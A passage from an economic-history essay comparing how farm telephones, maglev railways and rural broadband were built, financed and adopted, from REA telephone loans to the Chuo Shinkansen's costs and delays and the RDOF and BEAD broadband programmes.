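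Town households did not go through anything similar, although the available figures cover all American households, including farms. *1930s Madison, Wisconsin, Column-Graphed*, a local-history blog post by Retiring Guy (2013), reports that 37% of households had telephones in 1927, 31% in 1932 and 35% in 1940. Telephone ownership among households as a whole had thus almost recovered from the Depression by 1940, when ownership on farms had not begun to recover. The share in towns must have been higher than 35% that year, because the overall figure includes farms, where telephones were less common.

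More than a third of the loss of farm telephones came before the Depression. Southern farms had a quarter of all farm telephones in 1920 but slightly more than half of the net loss over the next ten years. Arkansas lost over half of its farm telephones in the 1920s, while the share of Connecticut farms with a telephone rose from 52% to 66%. In the 1930s the losses spread to every region. Nebraska, which had kept nearly all its farm telephones through the 1920s, lost 44% of them.

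### Why a million farms gave up the telephone

Changes in farm incomes fit this pattern best. Crop prices collapsed in 1920 and 1921, so farmers struggled through the decade while cities prospered, and prices collapsed again after 1929. Farm incomes then rose quickly during the Second World War, and about 340,000 more farms had telephones in 1945 than in 1940. In Iowa, the share of farms with telephones fell from 84% in 1930 to 67% in 1940, then rose to 79% in 1945. Families who returned that quickly had probably stopped paying for lines that still mostly worked.

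The lines were in poor condition. Most dated from the first two decades of the century, and few of their owners had saved to replace them. In North Dakota, residents seldom paid for maintenance. The REA describes mutuals that had few repairmen, kept poor accounts and had members who were lax about paying their bills. It also describes wires that ran from fence posts to dead trees. Neighbours sometimes had to shout a message down the line from one house to the next. The REA had a reason to criticise the mutuals, since it had its own programme to justify, but the University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives' *Rural Telephone Cooperatives* also attributes many failures to poor business practices.

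The REA counts some 60,000 mutual systems and other telephone organisations in 1927, and the Wisconsin centre counts nearly 6,000, perhaps because it leaves out informal farmer lines. If the REA is right, the number of systems was still rising after 1920 while the number of farms with telephones fell, so a count of systems would not have shown the decline.

Power lines made matters worse after 1935. The farmers' telephone lines used a single wire, and hum from a new power line along the same road could drown out speech. A two-wire line picks up the same hum on both wires, so the receiver largely cancels it. Many small systems had to rebuild or close. The REA's loans for power lines therefore damaged the older telephone network, although they cannot explain its losses in the 1920s.

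The effect of higher rates after takeovers is harder to test. Bell began buying out independents on a large scale before the First World War. In *The People's Telephone*, MacDougall describes the independents as offering less reach and efficiency than Bell but more democratic access and local control. In a later book, *The People's Network*, he argues that independent telephony could have lasted if the federal government had not let Bell buy or undermine it. Fischer (2015) responded in a review, *Robert MacDougall, The people's network*. MacDougall attributes the Midwest's many telephones to its vigorous local politics, while Fischer points to statistical comparisons showing that the region simply had many well-off farmers. Fischer also notes that most other Western countries soon had a single national telephone company.

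The census figures support Fischer on this point. Farmers returned to the telephone during the war even though nobody reversed the takeovers. According to the REA, most mutuals also stayed in business through the Depression, so a change of owner cannot explain most of their lost members. Higher rates may still have led some families to give up their telephones, particularly where a larger company took over a neglected line and had to pay for repairs.

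Cars and radios could replace some uses of the telephone. Farms had 2.1 million cars by 1920, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, and 58.5% of farm dwellings had a radio by 1940. The radio replaced the operator's evening bulletin, and a car made it easier to visit neighbours or ask about prices in town. Cars and radios probably made the telephone easier to give up when money was short, but both were even more common on farms by 1950, when half a million more farms had telephones than in 1940. Kline's history of technology on farms supports reading giving up the telephone as a choice. *Review of Consumers in the Country* (Handy-Marchello, 2003) praises him for showing farmers who accepted new machines on their own terms.

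### The 1949 loans

When President Truman signed the rural telephone bill in 1949, he noted that about 40% of farms had telephones and almost 80% had electricity (Truman Library, 1949). Supporters of the bill wanted to repeat what the REA's loans had done for electricity. Bell and other telephone companies opposed it. Some industry witnesses said that the REA knew nothing about telephones and might pay for lines that duplicated the companies' own.

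The law, U.S. Congress' *To amend the Rural Electrification Act to provide for rural telephones* (1949), met some of these objections. Its main terms were:

- Existing telephone companies could borrow, as well as cooperatives and mutuals. For the first year the REA had to consider applications from existing companies before rival applications to serve the same subscribers.
- Borrowers could use up to 40% of a loan to refinance old debts.
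- "Rural" meant outside any town or village of more than 1,500 people.
- The REA had to seek assurance that service would reach as many rural users as practical.
- Where a state regulated telephone companies, the borrower first needed its permission.

Telephone loans had the same terms as the REA's electric loans, 2% interest for up to 35 years. Applicants waiting in mid-1950 sought $56 million to connect 143,000 new subscribers and improve service for 116,000 others, or about $216 per subscriber. Repaying that over 35 years would cost each subscriber 72 cents a month at 2% interest, compared with 96 cents at 4%. The low rate helped, but small companies needed long-term credit even more, and private lenders rarely offered it to them.

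The REA would lend only for dial service, not for repairs to the old lines. It allowed no more than eight homes on a line and required a bell that rang only in the house being called. Most mutuals were too small to afford a dial exchange, so they had to merge. In Iowa, 29 small companies sent representatives to a first meeting in late 1949. By June 1950 a new cooperative had brought together 43 companies, and eventually it included 67.

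| Date | Borrowers | Total lent |
|---|---|---|
| June 1950 | 17 loans | $3.4 million |
| 1952 | 190 | $82.3 million |
| 1955 | 351 | $234 million |
| 1960 | 705 | Nearly $700 million |

In the mid-1960s, companies were asking to borrow more than the REA had to lend. Congress created a Rural Telephone Bank in 1971 to lend at higher rates, and in 1973 it kept the 2% loans mainly for the most sparsely populated areas. By 1980, 93% of all American households had telephone service, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003).

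### How much of the recovery came from the loans

The REA's telephone loans did not contribute to the recovery of the 1940s. The agency approved its first telephone loan in February 1950 and celebrated the first connections that September, but earlier growth accounted for most of the 2.06 million farms with telephones in that year's census. Indiana shows how far farmers got without the loans. A Purdue University study found that the share of the state's farms with telephones had returned to 66% by 1948, the same as in 1920, according to Indiana Public Media's *Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (2013). The census figure for 1950 is lower, at 62%.

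Lewis (2026), in *Early Last-Mile Telephones*, credits federal subsidies with the expansion of the 1950s. The share of farms with telephones rose from 38% in 1950 to 65% in 1959, but the country also lost 1.7 million farms, and those without telephones were probably more likely to disappear. The number of farms with telephones grew by about 350,000, which would have raised the share to only about 45% if the total number of farms had stayed the same. In the previous ten years, when there were no federal loans, the number of farms with telephones had grown by 530,000.

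The loans may have mattered most in the South, where nine-tenths of the new farm telephones of the 1950s went. Southern farms gained 145,000 telephones in the 1940s and 318,000 in the next nine years. North Carolina's total almost tripled. Southern incomes were also rising, and separating the effect of the loans from that of rising incomes would require comparing counties with and without loans, as Kitchens and Fishback did for electricity.

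Telephone counts also leave out much of what the loans bought. Almost half of the subscribers in the 1950 applications already had a telephone but needed one that worked. Companies that converted to dial service told the REA that subscribers who had averaged fewer than two calls a day now made up to ten. One Virginia system had served its patrons well for 50 years, but it was designed for about 100 telephones and had nearly 700. More than 70% of call attempts failed until an REA loan paid for a new exchange.

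### Counting the cost of upkeep

A hypothetical example shows how neglect and falling incomes can together close a party line. Suppose 20 families share a line that costs $100 a year to maintain, and each family values it at 50 cents a year for every neighbour it can reach. Each pays $5 and gets service worth $9.50. If five families leave in a bad year, the other 15 each pay $6.67 for service worth $7, and the line stays open. If a sixth leaves, the remaining 14 each pay $7.14 for service worth $6.50. More of them quit, which raises the cost and lowers the value for the rest, until the line closes.

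If the members skip repairs for 15 years and the line then needs $200 of work a year, each family owes $10 a year even if all 20 still share the bill. The service is worth only $9.50 a year to each of them, so the line fails even though no one has lost income. During those 15 years, the service would have looked very cheap because the members weren't paying for repairs.

The REA's engineers tried to reduce this cost as well as the cost of building. From the late 1950s they had borrowers bury cables so that ice and wind could not bring them down, and by 1973 about 95% of the outside lines the agency financed went underground. The agency also insisted on proper accounts, which many small companies had never kept.

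In 1920, a forecaster who looked only at whether lines had been built, or at how many people used them, would have judged the farm telephone a success. To predict the trouble that followed, the forecaster would also have needed to ask how much money each line needed every year for poles, wire and repairs, and whether its members could still pay that after a bad harvest.

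## Magnetic levitation trains, 1970s to 2026

Nobody gains much from a magnetic levitation (maglev) railway until a whole line is finished, whereas ten farm families could put up a telephone wire and start talking to each other at once. German and Japanese engineers had working high-speed maglev trains by the early 1990s, but in December 2026 only one high-speed maglev line carries paying passengers, a 30 km link between Shanghai and its airport. Japan is building a much longer one, which will probably open at least nine years late.

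### Why a maglev needs its own line

The underside of the German train, the Transrapid, wraps around the edges of a raised track called a guideway. Electromagnets in the wrapped part pull the train up towards the guideway, and electronics keep adjusting the current to hold a gap of about a centimetre. The Japanese train carries superconducting magnets cooled to -269°C. It runs on rubber wheels up to about 150 km/h, and above that speed its magnets interact with coils in the guideway strongly enough to lift it, according to The B1M's article *Delayed*. In both designs, coils along the guideway also drive the train by producing a magnetic field that moves forward and pulls the train with it.

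Half of a maglev's motor is in the guideway, so builders have to make every kilometre of it specially. Maglevs and ordinary trains cannot run on each other's tracks. A conventional high-speed railway can open in parts because its trains can also run on older track. France opened the southern part of its Paris–Lyon line in 1981, and the trains used old track for the rest of the journey until 1983.

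Suppose two cities are 200 km apart and the existing train averages 120 km/h, so the trip takes 100 minutes. A new railway averaging 240 km/h would save 50 minutes, and a maglev averaging 400 km/h would save 70. If the builders finish only the first 50 km, the new railway saves 12.5 minutes, a quarter of its full benefit. Maglev passengers have to change trains, and if that takes ten minutes they save 7.5 minutes, about a tenth of the full benefit.

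### The trains worked

The Transrapid consortium, which included Siemens and ThyssenKrupp, built a 31.5 km test track in Emsland, north-west Germany, in 1983. One of its trains reached 450 km/h there in June 1993, according to *Germany’s only maglev test track to be dismantled by 2034* (Savenkova and Stolchnev, 2025). Japan began maglev research in 1962. A test vehicle reached 517 km/h on a seven-kilometre track in 1979, and a train carrying people reached 552 km/h in 1999, according to *Can Japan’s Maglev Line Project Stay on Track for 2036?*. The Japanese record has since risen to 603 km/h.

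In 2006 human error caused a Transrapid crash on the Emsland track that killed 23 people. The crash can't have been the main reason German lines failed, since plans for two of the three had already collapsed, and the government gave cost as its reason for cancelling the third. Savenkova and Stolchnev report that people largely blamed the crash for the end of the consortium in 2012.

### The projects and their costs

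| Line | Early cost estimate | Latest estimate or final cost | Who was to pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin–Hamburg, 292 km | 8.9 billion marks | 9.8 billion marks in 1997, and rising | Federal government for the guideway, companies for the rest | Cancelled 2000 |
| Metrorapid, Dortmund–Düsseldorf, 79 km | €3.2 billion | €3.2 billion | Federal and state governments, with private money | Cancelled 2003 |
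| Munich airport, 37 km | €1.85 billion | Well over €3 billion | Mainly the federal and Bavarian governments | Cancelled 2008 |
| Shanghai airport, 30 km | 8.9 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan | Mainly state-owned companies | Opened |
| Shanghai–Hangzhou, about 170 km | 35 billion yuan | No final figure | Chinese public bodies | Shelved |
| Baltimore–Washington, about 60 km | Over $10 billion | Nearly $20 billion | A private company, hoping for Japanese loans and federal help | Federal support withdrawn 2025 |
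| Tokyo–Nagoya, 286 km | 5.52 trillion yen | 11 trillion yen | The railway company JR Central | Under construction |

The German government agreed to pay up to 6.1 billion marks for the Berlin–Hamburg guideway, while a group of companies would supply the trains and Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, would run them. During planning, passenger forecasts fell and the expected cost of the guideway rose. Ministers considered making part of the line single-track to save money. In February 2000 they and Deutsche Bahn abandoned the project because the government would not raise its limit and the companies would not take on the extra risk. Deutsche Bahn instead upgraded the existing railway to 230 km/h, and the faster trains began running in December 2004.

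The Metrorapid would have linked the cities of the Ruhr, where stations are so close together that a train would have had to brake soon after reaching high speed. The federal government offered about €1.75 billion, but the state of North Rhine-Westphalia could not raise the rest. Its premier, Peer Steinbrück, dropped the project in June 2003.

Munich's line would have cut the trip from the city to the airport from 40 minutes to 10, according to DW's *End of the Line* (2008). The Local's *Munich's Transrapid maglev project axed* traces the cost estimate of €1.85 billion to a 2002 feasibility study. In September 2007 the federal government agreed to pay up to €925 million and Bavaria €500 million. Six months later, the industry told ministers that the cost had passed €3 billion. The increase of more than €1.15 billion was larger than the federal government's whole contribution, and the transport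 minister refused to pay more. Hochtief, which would have done much of the construction, said it had taken no part in the original estimate and that the new figure was the first proper overview of the costs. The two governments had therefore agreed on their contributions before Hochtief had priced the work.

### Minutes saved per billion euros

The Berlin–Hamburg decision allows a direct comparison between maglev and conventional rail, because both options were for the same route. Upgrading the existing railway cost about €650 million and cut the fastest trip from roughly 130 minutes to about 90. The maglev would have taken about an hour and was estimated in 1997 to cost 9.8 billion marks (about €5 billion).

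| Option | Cost | Journey time | Minutes saved | Minutes saved per €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded railway | €0.65 billion | 90 minutes | 40 | About 62 |
| Maglev instead of the upgrade | €5 billion | 60 minutes | 70 | 14 |
| Maglev added after the upgrade | €5 billion | 60 minutes | 30 | 6 |

The upgrade saved over four times as many minutes per euro as the maglev would have. Once the upgrade was open, the maglev could save passengers only another 30 minutes, which made the case for it less than half as strong. A good existing rival therefore reduces the value of a new technology without changing its cost, and spending money on the rival reduces that value further.

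The comparison favours the upgrade because the €650 million excludes the government's heavy earlier spending on rebuilding the line after reunification. It also leaves out the number of travellers, which a one-hour journey would probably have increased. Correcting for either omission is unlikely to close the fourfold gap.

### Shanghai's short line and its missing extension

Shanghai opened the only commercial Transrapid line, which began regular service in 2004. Its trains reached 431 km/h for a few minutes per trip. The line was short enough for the city to pay for as a demonstration, and it was of some use without an extension. But it ends at a metro station well outside the centre, so most passengers have to change, and in its early years most of its seats were empty.

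The central government had approved an extension of the Shanghai maglev to Hangzhou by 2006. Residents along the route protested in early 2008, worried about radiation and the value of their homes, and the authorities suspended the plan. In 2010 China opened an ordinary high-speed railway between the two cities that took about 45 minutes. A maglev might have taken half an hour, but only the railway's trains could continue to other cities.

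### Baltimore to Washington

The American plan was to use the Japanese trains between Baltimore and Washington. On 1 August 2025, after nearly a decade of planning, the Federal Railroad Administration cancelled more than $26 million in grants, according to METRO Magazine's *Federal Railroad Administration Cancels Grant Funds for Maryland’s SCMAGLEV Rail Project* (2025). The agency cited delays and rising costs, and found that the line would do unresolvable harm to federal property, including that of the National Security Agency. The environmental review had been paused since August 2021. Amtrak's fastest trains already make the trip in about half an hour, so even a 15-minute maglev would have saved less than a minute for each billion dollars spent. The cancellation does not prevent another company from proposing a maglev.

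### Who pays for Japan's Chuo line

Central Japan Railway (JR Central, or JR Tokai) runs the Tokaido Shinkansen, the bullet-train line between Tokyo and Osaka. By 2011 that line was ageing and nearly full, and the government decided to plan a second route, the Chuo Shinkansen. Its maglev trains would take 40 minutes from Tokyo to Nagoya, compared with about 90 now, and 67 minutes from Tokyo to Osaka. The Japan Times' *JR Tokai begins building maglev train stations* (2014) reported that JR Central planned to open the Nagoya section in 2027 and pay for the whole line itself.

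The state has lent money for construction but has not covered any of the cost with grants. JR Central borrowed 3 trillion yen for the line through the government's railway construction agency, according to 日本時事新聞's *リニア総工事費、JR東海の公表値は11兆円のまま 再増額の発表なし、当初の約2倍* (2026), a Japanese news report. State loans brought the planned Osaka opening forward by up to eight years from the original date of 2045, according to the transport ministry's (国土交通省) project outline, *リニア中央新幹線の概要*.

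JR Central raised its cost estimate for the Nagoya section from 5.52 trillion yen to 7.04 trillion in 2021 and 11 trillion (roughly $70 billion) in October 2025. *Notice Concerning Total Construction Costs for the Chuo Shinkansen Section* (2025) attributes 2.3 trillion yen of the latest increase to rising prices, including a reserve of 1 trillion for future rises, and 1.2 trillion to difficult construction. The rock in the mountain tunnels proved more brittle than surveys had suggested, so crews had to dig wider tunnels, reinforce them and dispose of more soil. More demanding specifications added 0.4 trillion.

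The company plans to pay mostly with cash from its existing railways, plus about 2.4 trillion yen of new borrowing. It expects total revenue to rise by only about 70 billion yen in the year after the Nagoya opening, because many of the passengers would come from its own bullet trains. That increase would roughly match the interest on the new borrowing, which would be 72 billion yen a year at the 3% rate the company assumes. It estimates a profit before tax and one-off items of 65 billion yen that year, compared with the 715 billion the group forecasts for the year ending March 2027.

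Those figures assume a fare only 700 yen above today's bullet train, and each extra 1,000 yen would bring in about 30 billion yen a year if no passengers left. JR Central can afford the line because it owns the bullet train and can spend those profits on the new line. None of the German projects had a comparable source of money. After the 2025 increase, the credit-rating agency JCR found no immediate effect on the company's rating (*Central Japan Railway Announces Approximately 4 Trillion Yen Increase*, 2025). JR Central has said it would slow construction if its finances weakened, which protects the company but makes the opening date less certain.

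### Nine kilometres in Shizuoka

The route passes under the mountains of northern Shizuoka prefecture for 8.9 km, about 3% of the distance to Nagoya, and has no station there. Heita Kawakatsu, then governor, objected in 2017 that the tunnel could drain water from the Oi River, which supplies the region's tea farms and hydroelectric dams. JR Central promised to pump water back. Its own reports forecast a loss of about two tonnes of water a second, according to The B1M. Shizuoka would bear this risk and gain very little from the line.

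A landowner could make an electric cooperative's line more expensive, but the cooperative could usually route the line around the property. A maglev at 500 km/h needs a nearly straight route, and JR Central could not open a useful line with a gap in the mountains. Shizuoka Prefecture, where that gap would have been, therefore had a veto over the other 277 km.

The deadlock eased in 2024, when Kawakatsu resigned after a remark that insulted farmers and shopkeepers. His successor, Yasutomo Suzuki, resumed the talks. In January 2026 JR Central and the prefecture signed a document on compensation for any loss of water, and in March they finished discussing 28 issues. On 18 July they signed the conservation agreement that the prefecture required before the main work could start. The local newspaper 静岡新聞 reported in *リニア静岡工区の着工 鈴木知事が7月7日に容認を正式表明へ* that the company also had to complete procedures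 under other laws, including those on rivers and earthworks.

JR Central had still not begun tunnelling in Shizuoka when it published its half-year accounts on 28 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *リニア開業時期の見通し、JR東海が年内の公表を断念 国交相「一日も早く」* (2026). Crews must drill exploratory holes towards the neighbouring prefecture and prepare work yards before they can dig the access shafts and the tunnel. The work will take more than ten years, so the line is unlikely to open before 2036, according to News On Japan's *Shizuoka Approves Start of Maglev Construction After Nine-Year Dispute*. JR Central's financial calculation uses 2035 only as a placeholder.

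The dispute with Shizuoka explains only part of the delay. Jiji Press' *Nagoya Station for Maglev Line to Be Completed in 2033 or Later* (2026) reports that the new Nagoya station will not be ready before 2033, partly because workers have to clear underground obstacles. In Tokyo, damage to a boring machine stopped work on one tunnel in July 2026, and JR Central expected inspections to take at least six more months. Even if Shizuoka had consented in 2017, the line would probably have missed its 2027 target, although JR Central may have hurried less elsewhere once it knew that the Shizuoka section would be finished last.

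By the end of September 2026, JR Central had acquired about 85% of the land. It had promised a new opening schedule by the end of the year, but on 18 November its president, Shunsuke Niwa, said meeting that deadline had become difficult, citing delays in construction and in reviewing costs, according to Jiji Press' *JR Tokai to Delay Release of Maglev Line Opening Schedule* (2026). The official cost was still 11 trillion yen in early November, when some Japanese media reported that the company was considering raising it again.

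### The case for building maglev anyway

JR Central mainly argues that Japan needs a second line even if the first is excellent. The Tokaido Shinkansen runs through areas where strong shaking is expected in a major Nankai Trough earthquake, and the new maglev line would keep the country's largest cities connected if the old one closed. Judging the project by minutes saved per billion spent leaves out this benefit. But a conventional second line would also provide a backup, could share trains with the existing network and could open in stages, so the earthquake argument alone does not justify choosing maglev.

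The case for the maglev depends on its speed. According to *統合報告書 2025* (2025), the annual report of JR Central (JR東海), bullet trains win a larger share of travellers from airlines as journeys get shorter, and the company expects the maglev to attract air passengers and create new trips. This argument is much stronger for Osaka than for Nagoya, because trains and planes compete on the Tokyo–Osaka route. The revenue estimate of 70 billion yen covers only the Nagoya stage. Saving more than an hour to Osaka could bring in considerably more, but JR Central has to finish the expensive Nagoya stage before it can find out.

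Supporters also argue that the first line of a new system carries development costs that later lines would share. When Germany dropped the Munich project, industry observers told DW that the Transrapid was unlikely to sell abroad without a showcase at home. China has kept the possibility of later lines open. Its train maker CRRC continues to develop the Transrapid under licence and is also testing a train that uses superconducting principles similar to Japan's. Large projects of many kinds exceed their budgets, so the doubling of Japan's costs isn't by itself evidence against maglev.

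### Slower maglevs in cities

Urban maglevs run at about 100 km/h, and a city can build one as a complete short line. Birmingham airport in England opened a 600-metre link in 1984 and closed it in 1995, when its parts had become hard to replace. West Berlin built the M-Bahn across a gap that the Berlin Wall had left in the underground network. The Wall had fallen by the time regular service began in 1991, and the city soon removed the M-Bahn to restore the underground line.

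Asian lines have done better. Japan's Linimo opened near Nagoya in 2005 for a world's fair, and Changsha and Beijing opened lines in 2016 and 2017. South Korea's line at Incheon airport also opened in 2016, but it carried far fewer passengers than planners expected and stopped running for about three years starting in 2022.

A city that chooses one of these lines avoids the risk of a half-finished route but gives up most of the speed, so the maglev has to compete with metros and trams on cost, noise and maintenance. Thousands of kilometres of existing line keep metro and tram suppliers in business, but a city with an unusual maglev may struggle to find spare parts, as Birmingham did.

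## Broadband, 1990s to 2026

Unlike maglev, home broadband, an always-on internet connection much faster than dial-up, could use wires that most American homes already had. Telephone companies sent data over their copper lines at frequencies above the human voice, a method called DSL, and cable television companies used spare channels. Both could install equipment at their own end and add customers one at a time by putting a modem in each home. The first subscriber could reach the whole existing internet, so broadband had a high stand-alone value. By 2007 about half of American adults had it at home.

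This shortcut worked best in towns. DSL signals weaken with distance and give poor service more than about five kilometres from the exchange, and cable companies had rarely run lines to farms.

### The long-distance fibre boom

Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light, and in the late 1990s many companies rushed to lay it between cities. Their investors commonly believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko (2010) recounts in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* that in 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated a claim, which it credited to the internet carrier UUNET, that traffic doubled every 100 days.

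Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, had checked this claim. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, found that traffic grew at that pace in 1995 and 1996 but doubled only about once a year before and after. The table extends their estimate for the end of 1996 at both rates. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| End of year | Estimated US traffic (terabytes a month) | If it doubled every year | If it doubled every 100 days |
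|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

By 2000 the popular forecast that internet traffic would double every three months was about a thousand times too high, as simple arithmetic could have shown. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown at that rate since 1994, each of the world's internet users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, but most had modems that could receive at most 28,000.

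People also misread the evidence from individual links. When Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, it announced brisk use of the new capacity, which seemed to confirm that demand was unlimited. Coffman and Odlyzko found from daily figures that traffic had risen by less than a third.

Builders laid 100 million miles of fibre worldwide in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Each cable holds many fibres, so the cables covered a far shorter distance. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, or "lit," in 2001. In Washington, D.C., companies dug up the same streets so often that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching, as Charles Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The price of a ten-year contract for one type of line fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8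 million. By 2002 the industry had seen more than 60 bankruptcies, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*. WorldCom and Global Crossing were among the largest.

Global Crossing failed even though its demand forecast was right. Odlyzko (2023) explains, in an email in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, that the company planned its transatlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double every year. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but they did not, and prices collapsed. A builder with an accurate forecast can therefore lose money because competitors believe a bad one, and this risk also applies to computing sites for AI.

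The 5% figure exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of a route is digging the trench, and adding spare fibres to an open trench costs little. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, a study of American long-distance networks, separates the routes each company owned from those it leased or swapped with others. It concludes that too many companies entered the business through swaps and leases, but that they did not physically build too many networks.

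Long-distance fibre needed complementary infrastructure too. In 2001 fast connections to homes were scarce, so few households could have used the glut of capacity between cities even if it had been free. Use recovered as home broadband spread. By 2006 internet telephone calls were helping to fill the idle fibre, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006).

Odlyzko's impression is that companies never lit much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. The empty conduits beside it were more useful. Carriers commonly buried four conduits and filled only one, then later pulled newer fibre through the others. Lumen, which now owns several of the boom's networks, plans to add 34 million miles of intercity fibre by the end of 2028, largely to meet demand from AI. Some of it will go through conduits from the dot-com years, according to Telecom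 Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025). The original investors mostly lost their money, but the trenches they paid for were still reducing later owners' costs 25 years on.

### Five homes to the mile, or fifty

Companies deciding whether to run fibre down a road look at the cost per home passed, which is the cost of the line divided by the number of homes close enough to connect to it. Suppose a mile of fibre costs $40,000 wherever it goes, 60% of the homes it passes subscribe, and the company borrows the money at 6% for 25 years.

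| | 5 homes per mile | 50 homes per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per home passed | $8,000 | $800 |
| Subscribers per mile | 3 | 30 |
| Cost per subscriber | $13,333 | $1,333 |
| Monthly loan payment per subscriber | $86 | $8.60 |

The calculation leaves out running costs and the short connection from the road to each house. If each subscriber's bill leaves $30 a month after running costs, the denser mile is very profitable. On the sparser mile, three subscribers can repay a loan of about $14,000, and someone else has to provide the other $26,000. A one-time grant is enough if the three keep subscribing. The $26,000 is hypothetical, but Michigan has awarded one electric cooperative a similar amount per mile, about $22,000, in a $60 million grant to bury 2,726 miles of fibre.

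### An auction that rewarded low bids

In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, tried to find the smallest grants that would persuade companies to serve rural homes. Its Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) used a reverse auction, in which the amount on offer falls and the company willing to accept the least wins. The rules favoured bids that promised faster service with shorter delays. The auction ended on 25 November and awarded $9.2 billion over ten years to 180 bidders, according to the *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund* page of USAC, which pays out the money. Winners promised service at a billion bits a second for more than 85% of the locations.

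The FCC examined most of the winners' finances and engineering plans only after the auction. It then rejected over a third of the winning bids by value, according to Telecompetitor's *RDOF Defaults Keep Coming; "Penny Wise, Pound Foolish"*. In August 2022 the FCC turned down LTD Broadband, a small wireless company that had won $1.3 billion, and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, which had won $885 million.

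Other winners withdrew later as construction costs rose. By 2025 bidders had defaulted on $3.3 billion of the $9.2 billion, and about 1.9 million of 5.2 million locations had lost their promised service, according to a Benton Institute study reported by the trade publication Fierce Network. The abandonment rate was about 36% and could rise if more winners fail to build.

The auction's design made some of this likely. If three companies estimate that an area needs a subsidy of $2 million, $3 million and $4 million, the company with the lowest estimate wins, and its estimate is the most likely to be too low. Economists call this the winner's curse. A bidder could also win without first proving that it could build, so it faced little immediate penalty for optimism.

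A default can leave an area worse off than if nobody had bid, because other programmes treat the area as already covered. Penalties discourage careless bids, but they also give a struggling winner a reason to delay its withdrawal. In February 2024 trade groups, local governments and others asked the FCC for lighter penalties, so that areas facing default could qualify for the next federal programme, BEAD, in time. The FCC refused a general amnesty, according to Community Networks' *FCC Rejects Broader Relief For Growing List Of RDOF Defaulters*. When an Arkansas electric cooperative gave up part of its RDOF award around the start of 2026, some of its rural locations lost access to both programmes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RDOF Default Leaves Some Rural Areas Without BEAD Path* (2026).

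### BEAD's long road to the first connection

The next programme, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), checked more before it awarded anything. Congress created it in November 2021 with $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divided the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Each then had to pass through several stages. The counts are for April 2025, from NTIA's *BEAD Progress Dashboard* (2025).

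1. Write an initial proposal and get NTIA's approval. All 56 had done so.
2. Let companies, local governments and others challenge the list of homes without good service. Fifty had finished.
3. Choose the companies that would build. Forty-one had started and four had finished.
4. Publish a final proposal for comment, then submit it to NTIA. Three had published one.
5. Sign an agreement with NTIA and contracts with the companies, which then need permits.

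On 6 June 2025 the Trump administration's NTIA dropped the preference for fibre, told states to favour the lowest-cost bids, and made them cancel their provisional awards and choose again. Michigan had already worked through 392 applications. Louisiana had been ready to make awards before the 2024 election, according to the POTs and PANs industry blog post *NTIA Trying to Regulate Through BEAD*.

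NTIA credits the new rules with about $21 billion in savings and more competition among bidders. *Phase II Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation* (2026), from a research centre at Michigan State University, reports that the extra planning pushed the rollout into 2026, although some changes may speed up completion. It also reports that the number of eligible locations has fallen by more than half since 2022. That fall accounts for some of the savings NTIA credits to the new rules.

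The BEAD program connected its first home, in Ogallala, Nebraska, on 14 May 2026, 1,641 days after the law was signed, according to Free State Foundation's *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location* (2026). NTIA's *BroadbandUSA Monthly Newsletter* (2026) describes the home as one of the first. NTIA approved the last state plan, from Illinois, on 25 August. Together the plans cover 3.79 million locations for $18.19 billion, or about $4,800 each, according to Neenan's *With all BEAD Plans Approved* (2026). Fibre will serve 63% of the locations and satellites 22%. More than $21 billion of the program's funding had no settled use.

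An official national total of connected homes is hard to find, but it was probably a small fraction of 3.79 million in late 2026. Arkansas made its first payment to a provider only in October (Krishnan, 2026, *Arkansas Makes First BEAD Disbursement as Broadband Projects Move Into Implementation*). Texas had put its grants on hold for an audit. Michigan signed contracts with 17 of its 29 grant winners in August, and each winner has four years to finish most of its construction. Some homes will therefore get service nearly nine years after Congress approved the money. By contrast, the REA's borrowers built over 250,000 miles of power line in the agency's first five years.

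The plans also leave out an estimated 900,000 eligible locations, which would cost another $5.3 billion to reach, according to the Vernonburg Group, a consultancy (Neenan, 2026, *Vernonburg Estimates 900K Remaining BEAD Locations, $5.3 Billion in Extra Deployment Costs*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department sent states lists of locations for a new funding round, which will take about nine months (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*).

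RDOF chose winners within a year of its launch, but its delay came afterward, when it lost over a third of its commitments. BEAD took more than four years to choose winners, and it is too early to know how many of them will default. Most signed contracts only in 2026, so there has been little time to see whether their bids hold up as costs rise.

### South Korea and the electric cooperatives

By the end of 2002, only four years after its first commercial broadband service, South Korea had about 10 million subscriptions and roughly 15 million households. The government had helped pay for a national fibre backbone that served schools and public offices, which made the state an anchor customer, and it lent operators money at low interest rates. Thousands of internet cafés, where people played online games, gave operators large customers in every city and showed the public how a fast connection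 could be used.

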